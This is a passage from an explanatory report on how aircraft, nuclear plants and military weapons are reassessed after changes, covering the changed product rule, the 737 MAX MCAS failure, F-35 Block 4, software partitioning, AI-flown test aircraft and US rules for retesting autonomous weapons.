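After the MAX accidents, the FAA and other aviation authorities formed the International Authorities Working Group (IAWG). Its *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) proposed that regulators compare each proposed aircraft with a "reference type design" when deciding whether it needs a new certificate. The reference is the original design, or a later version that the manufacturer has shown to meet the standards as a whole. In the example of the five weight increases, the FAA would compare the fifth version with the original and see growth of 22 per cent, even if the engineers started from the fourth.

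The FAA committee generally opposed having a reference design separate from the immediate starting point, but it drafted a version in case the FAA went ahead. An airliner would need a new certificate if it met at least three of five criteria:

- a change to the main physical configuration or overall construction;
- a large structural change, such as a fuselage more than 40 per cent longer or a wing more than 30 per cent larger;
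- accumulated changes across critical systems or the crew's controls and displays;
- engines that work on a different principle;
- an increase of more than 45 per cent in thrust or maximum weight.

An aircraft would need ten successive 4 per cent increases to pass the weight threshold, and would then meet only one criterion. Even so, the committee expected many existing products to be near or over the overall limit. It proposed a five-year transition, exemptions for safety fixes and special-purpose aircraft, and a further 10 per cent of growth for products already over the limit, which were those that had accumulated the most change.

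By July 2026 the committee had moved closer to the authorities' position. In its addendum, it accepted that a reference design must meet one dated set of standards throughout, without the reversions to older rules it had sought in 2024. In return, a manufacturer could use the standards from its original application date even if the project overran. One type certificate could also have several reference designs, so a manufacturer could start a new count by certifying a whole aircraft to newer standards.

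The addendum also redefines the assumptions used for certification. The committee noted a perception that the existing definition was a "wild card" for calling changes significant. Under the new definition, the assumptions would be the operating conditions, system architectures, behaviours, environments and intended uses under which the applicant demonstrates compliance. A change would invalidate them if it altered the hazards so much that the original methods of showing compliance no longer worked. The list is much clearer than the existing guidance, but the test is narrower than the one in the committee's 2024 draft, under which a new type of hazard could be enough alone. A hazard can be new even when the old methods can examine it adequately, as with Ariane 5's inertial unit.

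The addendum adds cockpit software updates to its examples of helicopter changes that are not significant, provided the updates do not affect how the crew interacts with the aircraft or require new verification methods. The committee reasons that software changes generally create no new hazards for the aircraft as a whole, but after the 737 MAX accidents, the conditions on crew interaction and verification matter more than that generalization.

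The FAA committee and the foreign authorities still disagree about whether a new safety rule can make a change significant. For example, regulators might discover a danger in fuel tanks and tighten the standard before a manufacturer redesigns a wing that contains tanks. The foreign authorities argue that the new standard may show that the original assumptions no longer hold. The committee replies that regulators have never judged significance this way, and that they would have to rank the importance of every amendment. It also objects that one important amendment would bring in the latest version of every other rule for the affected area. The committee would instead let the FAA impose a particular newer rule whenever the old one is inadequate.

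Existing law supports the authorities, since the FAA must consider related revisions to the regulations when it judges whether a change is significant. But under the FAA's own guidance, staff should not classify a change by the importance of a later amendment. The committee's solution is more predictable, though it depends on someone noticing, project by project, that an old rule has become inadequate. Until regulators agree, a foreign authority may call a change significant after the FAA has decided it is not, which delays approval and can leave the same model with different configurations in different countries.

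Nobody voted against either report. In December 2024, 12 of the 25 voting members agreed outright, 11 agreed with comments and two returned no ballot. In the 2026 vote, 16 of 23 members agreed outright, six, including Boeing, added a comment or exception, and one returned no ballot. The votes show agreement only within the industry, because every voting member represented a company or trade association. The foreign authorities took part as observers.

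In one of the 2024 comments, Textron Aviation's representative wrote that most products had no proper hazard and system safety assessments until 2012 or later. If so, engineers who modify an older aircraft may have no original analysis to use in tracing the effects of their changes. He also complained that the text kept changing until days before the vote, which left members too little time to review it.

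The FAA had hoped to update the rule by the end of 2025, Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. Instead, the agency's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) extended the committee's work. A 2024 law gives the FAA three years to publish a final rule, according to EPA's *US Changed Product Rule* (2024). The old tests of significance were still in force in August 2026.

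### Listed criteria for nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation uses a more explicit list. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a reactor operator may modify the plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. The operator judges the change against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the accidents that the plant must withstand. It needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in that report, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. It also needs approval if the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The last two criteria are a change to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material and a departure from the report's methods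 of evaluation.

A major aircraft change always needs approval, and the FAA uses the changed product rule to choose the standards. The nuclear rule determines whether the regulator must approve a change beforehand, and does not bring in newer standards. But it is better at catching small changes with serious effects. Under the nuclear rule, a minor software update that made a new type of accident possible would need approval. In aviation, a change can add a hazard and still not be significant, because the FAA applies its tests to the aircraft as a whole.

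Small steps can add up in nuclear plants too, because operators compare each change with the latest version of the safety analysis report. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses limits this for radiation doses. An increase counts as minimal only if it is no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the dose is 50 units and the limit is 100, the first change may add 5 units and the next 4.5. After five such changes the dose is about 70, and further steps can approach 100 but never reach it, whereas a fixed allowance of 4 per cent would compound without a ceiling.

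The nuclear criteria still depend on the quality of the operator's analysis. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant after concluding under this rule that the new design did not itself need prior approval. A tube in one of them leaked in January 2012, after less than a year of service, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The designer's computer model had underestimated the conditions that made the tubes vibrate.

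## How a small software change escaped reassessment on the Boeing 737 MAX

The rules for aircraft and nuclear plants are both based on the assumption that engineers know what a change affects. Engineers work this out through change impact analysis. They first list everything that changed, including parts, software values and operating limits. They then trace every function, failure and human task that depends on those items. If they find an assumption that is no longer true, they repeat the hazard assessment. Finally, they retest, choosing tests based on the new assessment because the old tests would cover only the old hazards.

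Boeing added some values to a table in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, a change that looked minor at first. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off after a faulty sensor signal triggered MCAS, the function that used the table. All 346 people on board died.

### From high-speed turns to low-speed stalls

The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous model, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. They help make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, as in a tight turn or just before a stall. According to the FAA (2020), Boeing chose to correct this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, which pushes the nose down and makes the column feel heavier. It works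 only in manual flight with the flaps up.

Boeing first built MCAS for steadily tightening turns at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the panel that examined the MAX's certification, found that without MCAS the aircraft might not have met the rules on manoeuvring. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable stall behaviour there. Because the tail has less effect at low speed, the software has to move the stabiliser farther to get the same result. Boeing raised the limit from about 0.6 degrees per activation to 2.5 degrees at the lowest speeds, about four times as much.

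The official accounts differ on the purpose of the extended function. The FAA describes it as a way to give the control column the required feel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not rule out that MCAS and two related functions together served as a stall protection system. Under FAA guidance, a single failure must not be able to trigger such a system by accident, but one could trigger MCAS. In the original certification, Boeing's stall tests with the wider speed trim system switched off had stopped one second after the stall warning. After the accidents, Boeing and the FAA tested stalls more extensively and found that the basic aircraft complied with or without MCAS. This supports the FAA's description, but nobody had that evidence when the MAX entered service.

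### What Boeing updated

Boeing recorded the change in its software requirements. Revision C had only the high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that most of the other documents were not updated to reflect the change.

| Document | What Boeing did |
|---|---|
| Software requirements | Added the low-speed values in Revision D |
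| System safety assessment | Stopped at Revision C |
| Functional hazard assessments | Adapted them from the 737 NG, but did not update them consistently as MCAS changed |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Ran it on Revision C, but did not revise the part on angle-of-attack failures to include MCAS |
| Preliminary safety assessment and certification plans | Did not add the low-speed extension |
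| Draft crew operating manual | Removed the information on MCAS at around the time of Revision D |

The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new assessment. The FAA gave the same reason publicly in 2019, saying that the change had not affected the most critical phase of flight.

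This reasoning makes some sense, because a given stabiliser movement has more aerodynamic effect at high speed. But it leaves out how long a false activation can last, how often it can recur and what else the pilots are dealing with.

### The assumption about pilots

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had come to assume these times in their designs. In four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome this without trouble.

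At the same rate, a false activation under the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have ended by itself after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. With the limit raised to 2.5 degrees, it could continue for more than nine seconds, so the size of the disturbance now depended on how quickly the pilot intervened rather than on the software limit.

The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events they expected. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight.

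A false activation could also repeat. If the sensor kept reporting a steep angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the electric trim switch, however briefly the pilot had pressed it. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed this and judged repeated activations no worse than one, assuming that the pilot would fully correct the stabiliser each time. If a pilot instead reversed only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees that MCAS moved it each time, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three activations, and each further activation would add another degree. When the board's pilots flew this failure in a simulator, they needed considerable attention and repeated use of the switch to control the aircraft.

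The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the first crash had faced the same failure, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew who didn't already know about the problem could work it out using existing procedures, and in November 2018 it ordered a revised procedure as an interim measure. One safe landing was weak evidence for that conclusion, and the second crash came four months later.

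### One sensor and its other effects

The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure how steeply the air meets the aircraft, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On the 737 NG, which has no MCAS, a false reading could trigger a stall warning and other misleading indications. On the MAX, it could also make MCAS push the nose down while the pilots were trying to understand those warnings.

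Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures missed this combination because it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not raise the rating, and nobody analysed the milder and more likely failure of one sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier programmes about how crews respond to false readings without formally validating them.

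The panel also objected to the probability calculation. Boeing rated one MCAS failure "hazardous", which limited its probability to one in ten million (10⁻⁷). Boeing multiplied the system's failure probability by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. The system's failure probability could then be as high as one in 10,000 and still meet the limit, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The panel thought the one-in-1,000 figure should not have been used to support a reliability claim, because it was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly.

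The second step of change impact analysis, tracing what depends on the change, was the best chance to catch the problem. Retesting would probably have missed it, because MCAS did what Boeing intended when the sensor worked. Even a new hazard assessment might have missed it if the engineers had kept the four-second assumption, because the stabiliser moves just over one degree in that time, however far above that the limit is set. The engineers first had to trace the change to the pilot's task and see that a quick, complete correction had become essential. By tracing back to the sensor, they would then have seen why a pilot might not manage it.

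### Who knew about MCAS

The record of what the FAA knew about MCAS is incomplete. Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on the system, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not have access to the contents of those briefings. It concluded that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that separate groups had received the information in fragments. FAA engineers would not have learned from Boeing's submitted documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated it to the Boeing unit authorised to act on the FAA's behalf.

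Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The panel disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways. It believed that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have asked for a formal review of this new use of the stabiliser. It also believed the review would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The panel already knew about the accidents when it made this judgement, but the FAA's engineers could not have raised the question without the details.

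The FAA board that assessed pilot training needs was not fully aware of MCAS, because Boeing had removed information about it from the draft operating manual in early 2016. Boeing had no formal process for getting every discipline to agree to the removal. The FAA had separately asked whether the many small differences between the NG and the MAX might together call for more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing them together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

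### The redesign

Boeing kept MCAS, because the MAX still needed it to comply with the rules, and changed how it responds to a bad signal. The FAA describes three main protections:

- The software compares the two sensors. If they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes steep, and the 2.5-degree maximum applies to that whole event even if the pilot uses the trim switch.
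- If the stabiliser still moves too far from its starting position, the software disables MCAS while the pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

The second and third protections matter because comparing sensors does not cover every failure. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues using the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could make only one movement even if that happened.

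Boeing also combined its separate safety analyses into one assessment, which covered the systems that send signals to MCAS and those that act on its commands. FAA staff could then trace a failure from one system to the next in a single document. The assessment revealed an unlikely but dangerous fault in the flight-control computer, unrelated to the sensors, that could also move the stabiliser and would have required the pilot to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor so that each of the two flight-control computers checks the other's stabiliser commands.

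In May 2019 the FAA's advisory board examined the redesigned software and was highly confident that it met its requirements, but a more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change the requirements themselves. The board also noticed that the integrated assessment had not formally covered how MCAS and the stabiliser controls interacted with the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift. Boeing supplied further analysis, which the board accepted.

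The FAA also re-examined the whole stabiliser control system and found wiring that did not meet a separation rule from 2007. The rule was part of the MAX's certification basis but not that of earlier 737s. The wiring had nothing to do with the accidents, but Boeing had to reroute it in 12 areas of the aircraft.

To check the assumptions about pilots, Boeing and the FAA put four airline crews through simulated failures without telling them what to do. Each crew flew at least four of seven scenarios, including one with a broken sensor vane at take-off. Four crews are too few to show how the slowest pilots would react, but testing them was better than relying on Boeing's own test pilots. The redesign also made the result less critical, because the FAA concluded that no failure in the system still required an immediate response from pilots.

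Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, but this fix could bring its own hazards. In 42 simulator tests, FAA crews pulled the right breaker, but they could not do so while properly strapped in or without being badly distracted. The FAA's test team concluded that the procedure might conflict with the rules on cockpit controls.

The FAA classified the redesign as not significant under the changed product rule, yet the agency's review took more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours. The classification is a poor indicator of how much analysis a change needs.

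### Widening the affected area

The 2019 panel wanted applicants to start from the whole aircraft and narrow down to the area affected by a change. The industry committee on the changed product rule instead recommends starting from the change and working outwards, in recommendations A18 and A19 of its July 2026 addendum, published by the FAA. Both recommendations would become non-binding FAA guidance.

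Under A18, the applicant would place every component, function or characteristic of the aircraft in one of four categories: directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. An indirectly affected part is unaltered but is subject to different conditions. In the committee's example of a new wing, the wing is directly affected, and the fuselage structure that holds it is indirectly affected because the loads on it have changed. The structure farther forward and aft is undetermined. Engineers could measure the strain there in flight and compare it with the original aircraft's. If the readings differ, they add that structure to the affected area and measure farther out until they find no difference.

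The final certification plan had to classify every part as affected or unaffected. A part counted as affected if engineers had not investigated it or their results were inconclusive. The applicant might be able to use old test data to show that an affected part still complied, but that would not change its classification.

Under A19, engineers would then widen the area according to the purpose of each rule. For system safety, they would include everything that contributes to the same chain of failures. For crew alerts, they would consider the workload in the whole cockpit, and for cybersecurity, they would trace the path an attacker could take through the network. A new cockpit display physically affects little beyond its mounting and wiring, but a misleading display could contribute to a failure elsewhere. The committee says an applicant who modernises the cockpit displays need not reassess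 the system that moves the landing gear, because that system does not contribute to the failures concerned.

MCAS shows why A18 would not be enough. An engineer could reasonably have called the angle-of-attack sensor unaffected, because the sensor and its job had not changed. Only the consequences of its failure had. Under A19, tracing the failure chain from the stabiliser through MCAS would show that the sensor was affected, and the workload test would show that the pilot was too.

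The committee's method could still miss a late change. The committee calls the method continuous but ties its completeness check to the certification plan, and Boeing extended MCAS during flight tests without updating its plans. The method would have caught the extension only if someone had reopened the analysis at that point.

### The cost of treating everything as affected

In 2024 the committee wanted applicants to consider practicality while drawing the boundary of the affected area. Foreign authorities objected, and the committee now agrees that engineers should first identify everything affected, and only then can the applicant ask for exceptions. This order stops an applicant from leaving a part out of the analysis just because updating it would be expensive.

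It can also create a lot of work. The FAA committee acknowledges that, in complex systems, proving that nothing has changed can take about as much effort as demonstrating compliance again. Late discoveries are especially expensive because the applicant has to extend its tests when the project is nearly finished. If the change is significant, a wider affected area also means more of the aircraft must meet the newest rules.

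A longer list could make a serious problem harder to find. At the time of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for five airliner families, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people. The review panel thought the number of small details in certification might already keep people from considering the aircraft as a whole. It therefore wanted the depth of each assessment to match the change's effect on the aircraft.

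Reserving full assessment for changes with significant effects is sensible once those effects are known, but Boeing had judged the effect of the MCAS extension to be small. Engineers need to check everything briefly before they decide what to assess fully. For each part connected to a change, they could ask what would happen if it failed and what the crew would then have to do. Answering these questions takes far less work than demonstrating compliance again, and the answers had changed for the angle-of-attack sensor.

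## Block upgrades and separated software in military aircraft

MCAS was one late addition to one aircraft, whereas fighter programmes add dozens of functions at a time. They keep doing so for decades because opposing forces keep building new missiles and radars. The programmes usually deliver these additions as a block upgrade, a package of hardware and software changes for a fleet already in production or service.

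Civil regulators play little part in approving military aircraft. In the United States, each armed service approves its own by issuing an airworthiness release (the name varies between services). The release permits flight in a stated configuration and sets limits on speed, weight and manoeuvring, among other things. A new configuration needs a new or amended release.

### How a block upgrade works

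The programme office and the forces that fly the aircraft first choose the capabilities they want. If one is a new missile, for example, engineers write requirements for it: the weapons bay must carry the weight, the radar must supply target data, the displays must show the missile's status, and the power and cooling systems must cope with any added equipment. They then integrate the changes so that they all work together on one aircraft.

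Developmental testers check the block against the specifications. Operational testers check whether ordinary crews can use it on realistic missions. Airworthiness engineers decide which old evidence still applies, ask for new evidence where it doesn't, and renew the release. The factory then builds the block into new aircraft, and maintenance crews retrofit older ones.

Packaging the changes saves money because each test campaign ties up instrumented aircraft, ranges and specialist crews. It also lets engineers examine the changes in combination. A block of 66 capabilities contains 2,145 possible pairs (66 × 65 ÷ 2). Most pairs are unrelated, but engineers have to confirm this. However, one late component can delay the whole package.

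### The F-35's Block 4

The US Defense Department set the original requirements for the F-35 fighter in 2000 and amended them in 2008, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). In 2012 a council of senior officers relaxed two targets that the aircraft was struggling to meet, the take-off distance of the short take-off version and the range of the Air Force version. With Block 4, the department wants to upgrade the aircraft to counter threats that have emerged since 2000. It expects to fly F-35s until 2088.

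In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026, including new weapons, radar improvements and technology to avoid collisions. It then added and removed capabilities more than once. By May 2024 the completion date had moved to 2029. A review team that the department commissioned found that many capabilities would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s, partly because of doubts about technical feasibility.

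The programme has since cut the package to what it thinks it can deliver by 2031, five years after the original date for the full set. Officials told GAO that they would postpone capabilities that need an upgraded engine and drop others that had stopped meeting the forces' needs before they were delivered. As of May 2025 the officials could not supply an approved list of what remained, and they acknowledged that the smaller package did not meet the intent of the original one.

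GAO put the cost growth at over $6 billion. The last full estimate, made in 2021, put the cost at $16.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion, and covered more capabilities than the programme now intends to deliver. No cost estimate existed for the reduced version when GAO reported.

Much of Block 4 depends on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion set of hardware and software that gives the jet a faster processor and more memory. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, expected to start delivering combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 in 2026, about three years late. The processor's design was immature, so its supplier delivered too few units, late and with quality problems. By July 2025 those problems had ended, but new sensors that give the pilot an all-round view and detect missiles were still in testing. The software was also unstable. Test pilots found that it did not start reliably, and the radar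 and cockpit displays had problems on the ground and in flight.

The F-35 programme had already tried smaller packages, originally planning to release Block 4 software every six months. Around 2020 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs its independent test office, reported that the process could not keep to that pace and that software changes often caused stability problems or damaged other functions. A shorter interval reduces the number of new interactions in each release, but engineers still have to check that the old functions work, and they have less time to do it.

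### Accepting jets that could not yet fight

Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft while it waited for the TR-3 software. The services at first refused to accept them, so the company parked them at its own sites. In July 2024, facing the prospect of more than 100 parked jets, the programme began accepting aircraft that were not capable of combat. It withheld about $5 million per aircraft, to be released in part as the company met criteria such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 it had accepted 174. The services used them for training, and the programme planned to start loading software with limited combat capability in July 2025.

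This amounts to approving the same aircraft for a narrower range of uses. The arrangement is sensible if everyone respects the limit, since pilots can learn to fly and land a jet without working missiles. But it also reduces the pressure on the manufacturer to finish, which is presumably why the programme held back the money.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the fleet's full mission capable rate, the share of time in which aircraft can perform all their assigned missions, fell from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. The share of time in which they could perform at least one mission fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to accepting new aircraft that were not mission capable because of software delays. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion work. GAO does not break the decline down by cause, so the software's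 share is unknown.

Block upgrades have also left several configurations of the F-35 in service at the same time, and each needs its own maintenance practices and parts. An engineer planning the next change therefore cannot assume that one analysis applies to every jet.

### What the F-35 record says about safety

Late deliveries, rising costs and low readiness are evidence about the F-35's management and performance, but they don't show that it is dangerous to fly. An aircraft that spends most of the year waiting for parts may be safe when it flies, and an upgrade delivered on time could contain a flaw as serious as the one in MCAS.

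Two findings in the 2025 audit are more relevant to safety. The first is that the displays and radar were unstable in flight, and a pilot who loses information at a bad moment may make a mistake. The second is that the company delivered aircraft with deviations from the contract. Of 830 distinct deviations, 475 were still open in March 2025, and some had been open for 15 years. They included parts that cracked or corroded early and parts that needed replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Programme officials called most of the deviations low risk but could not give GAO data to support this, because the details were scattered across hundreds of documents. A deviation from a contract is often harmless, but the officials had never assessed the deviations collectively, much as Boeing never assessed the many small differences between the 737 NG and the MAX together.

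### Separating flight software from mission software

If engineers had to prove again that an aircraft was safe to fly every time they added a radar mode, they would add few modes. Designers therefore try to separate flight-critical software from mission software, so that a mission update leaves the evidence for safe flight intact. Flight-critical software includes the flight and engine controls, whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Mission software handles such things as sensors, maps, target tracking and weapons.

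The simplest way to separate programs is to run them on separate computers. But each extra computer adds weight and needs power and cooling, so modern aircraft often run several programs on one machine and keep them apart by partitioning. Under ARINC 653, an industry standard for aircraft operating systems, each program gets its own area of memory and its own slots of processor time. The hardware blocks any attempt to write into another program's memory. If a mission program gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it at the end of its slot, and the flight control software still runs on time.

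Partitioning allows incremental certification, which is described in the civil aviation guidance document DO-297. The developer first gains acceptance for the shared computer and its operating system, then for each program on it, and finally for the combination. After changing one program, the developer produces new evidence for that program and its connections to the others, and reuses the existing evidence for everything else. The operating system has to meet the standard required of the most critical program it hosts, because the whole safety argument depends on it.

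Keeping programs in separate memory areas also does not fully isolate them. On a processor with several cores, two programs running at the same time can still compete for the same connection to memory, so a busy mission program can slow the flight controls without accessing their data. The FAA and EASA have written separate guidance on multi-core processors for this reason, and a developer has to measure or limit the interference before claiming that the programs are independent.

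### The Gripen E

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, made this separation a main selling point of its Gripen E fighter. The company had reason to take flight software seriously, because flight control problems caused early Gripens to crash in 1989 and 1993. Its slogan for the Gripen E is that engineers can write code in the morning and fly it in the afternoon. This is the manufacturer's own marketing claim, and it applies to mission software.

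Saab gave a more concrete demonstration between 28 May and 3 June 2025, when a Gripen E made three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing. The pilot handed over control, and Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range, where opponents track each other by radar and attack with missiles. It also signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real aircraft, an older Gripen D.

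The flights are good evidence that a company can put a new kind of mission software into a modern fighter without rebuilding the aircraft around it. But three flights with a pilot ready to take over provide very little evidence of how reliable the agent is. "Separation" is also a slightly misleading word, because Centaur chose where the aircraft went, so its commands had to cross from the mission side to the flight controls. The aircraft was protected by the pilot and by the flight-control system, which could reject dangerous commands.

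### Run-time limits and the X-62A

Engineers can make that protection explicit with a run-time limit, by putting a simple, thoroughly tested monitor between a complex program and the aircraft. The monitor lets the program's commands through as long as the aircraft stays within set bounds. If the aircraft is about to leave those bounds, the monitor hands control to an equally simple backup. The engineers have to prove that the monitor and the backup work, which is far easier than proving that the complex program always gives good commands.

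US fighters already use such a system to guard against failures by human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16s since 2014, compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

The hard part is deciding when the monitor should step in. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, and its backup pulls up at 5 g. The pull-up follows an arc with a radius of roughly v² ÷ (g(n − 1)), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the pull in g. The radius is about 1,000 metres, and the jet loses about 140 metres of height before it levels off. If the system takes one second to respond, the jet loses another 100 metres. The monitor therefore has to act before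 anything has gone wrong, when the jet is still at least 240 metres above the ground.

Engineers used this kind of protection on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It was built to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so a research computer can fly it, and safety mechanisms return control to the ordinary F-16 system. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 they flew it in close-range dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

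DARPA reported that the X-62A team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. That is more than the normal release process for a fighter could handle. Saab wants to leave the Gripen E's flight-critical code unchanged, whereas the X-62A team rewrote a good deal of its aircraft's code and relied on the fallback and on safety pilots. According to DARPA, the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

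The number of lines is a poor measure of risk, as the few values that Boeing added for MCAS show. The X-62A team had also noticed some differences between how the agents behaved in simulation and in the air, which it considered normal. The X-62A is a single aircraft, flown by test pilots who expect trouble, with engineers watching. An air force could not supervise every squadron as closely, so it would have to rely much more on the automatic limits.

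### What separation cannot contain

Separating software does not keep a safety limit valid when an upgrade changes how the aircraft flies. If an upgrade lets the diving jet carry heavy weapons, and the backup can then pull only 3 g, the jet loses about 270 metres of height in the pull-up rather than 140. With the one-second delay, the monitor has to act at 370 metres. A monitor still set to 240 would act too late to stop the jet hitting the ground, even though nobody had changed its code and every test of the partition would still pass.

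Software programs also share power and cooling. On the F-35, Block 4 and later upgrades need more of both than the programme originally projected, so the engine has to work harder to supply them. GAO reports that the extra wear shortens the engine's life and has added an estimated $38 billion to the programme's lifetime cost. An engineer who checked only software connections would miss the effect of a new radar mode on the engine.

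The mission systems and flight controls also share the pilot. A mission display that shows the wrong altitude, or floods the pilot with warnings, can cause a crash even if it sends no data to the flight controls. Tracing these effects requires the wider impact analysis that Boeing's engineers failed to do for MCAS. An attacker can also use a permitted connection, and many weapons received their cybersecurity requirements too late for designers to build in the defences.

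Even perfect separation does not prevent faults on the protected side. In January 2025 an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after water in the hydraulic fluid froze inside its landing gear. The pilot tried to free the nose wheel with two touch-and-go landings. According to the Air Force's investigation, after the second landing, sensors on the ice-jammed gear indicated that the jet was on the ground, and the flight controls switched to ground mode while the jet was in the air. The pilot ejected. No mission software was involved. As with Ariane 5, the software acted correctly on an assumption that was no longer true.

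Separation protects an armed aircraft and its pilot from the mission software, but its most important limit is that it does not protect people on the ground. A jet can stay within every bound on speed, height and load while its mission software picks the wrong vehicle as a target. Preventing such errors requires a different set of rules.

### Retesting autonomous weapons

In the United States those rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The main exemptions cover weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases,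 ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

A modified weapon needs a new review, at both stages, if it differs substantially from the approved one in any of five respects:

- its algorithms;
- its intended missions;
- the environments in which it will operate;
- its intended targets;
- the countermeasures that the designers expect from an adversary.

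Only the first of these is about the software. The others concern use and surroundings, which the directive handles better than the FAA's changed product rule, with its vaguer phrase "assumptions used for certification". But the directive's only test for "substantially" is whether the weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval, so a narrow, well-written approval protects much more than a loose one.

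After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change, even a small one, must go through enough verification and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools where they can, and must identify any new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. A drone might have states for searching, tracking, attacking and returning, and a table called the state transition matrix records which state can follow which. At the test office's direction, each new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change to the table may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

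This works well for rules that programmers write out. If an update lets the drone go from tracking to attacking after it loses its radio link, the table changes and the testers can see it. But if the developer retrains the neural network that recognises tanks, the drone may keep the same four states and the same table, yet attack different vehicles. The general duty to test any change still applies, but the more specific triggers may not, and it is doubtful that accurate target recognition counts as a "safety feature". Civil aviation's draft methods for machine learning are clearer here, because they tie the tests to data from the full range of operating conditions.

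The Department of Defense directive has no separate rule for weapons that keep learning in service. Read literally, its requirement to test any further change would apply to everything such a weapon learned, which favours models that stay frozen between updates. The directive also encourages frequent updates, because developers must demonstrate before fielding that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction is a change that needs testing, so the time needed for a repair depends on how long the tests take.

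Much of this depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office decides what data to collect and which extra tests to run. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about half.

A weapon can also change category with little or no change to its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If a unit dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval. It also requires the service that owns a weapon to watch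 for changes in the design or the operating environment that call for more testing, so a weapon that stays the same may need more testing if its opponents adapt.

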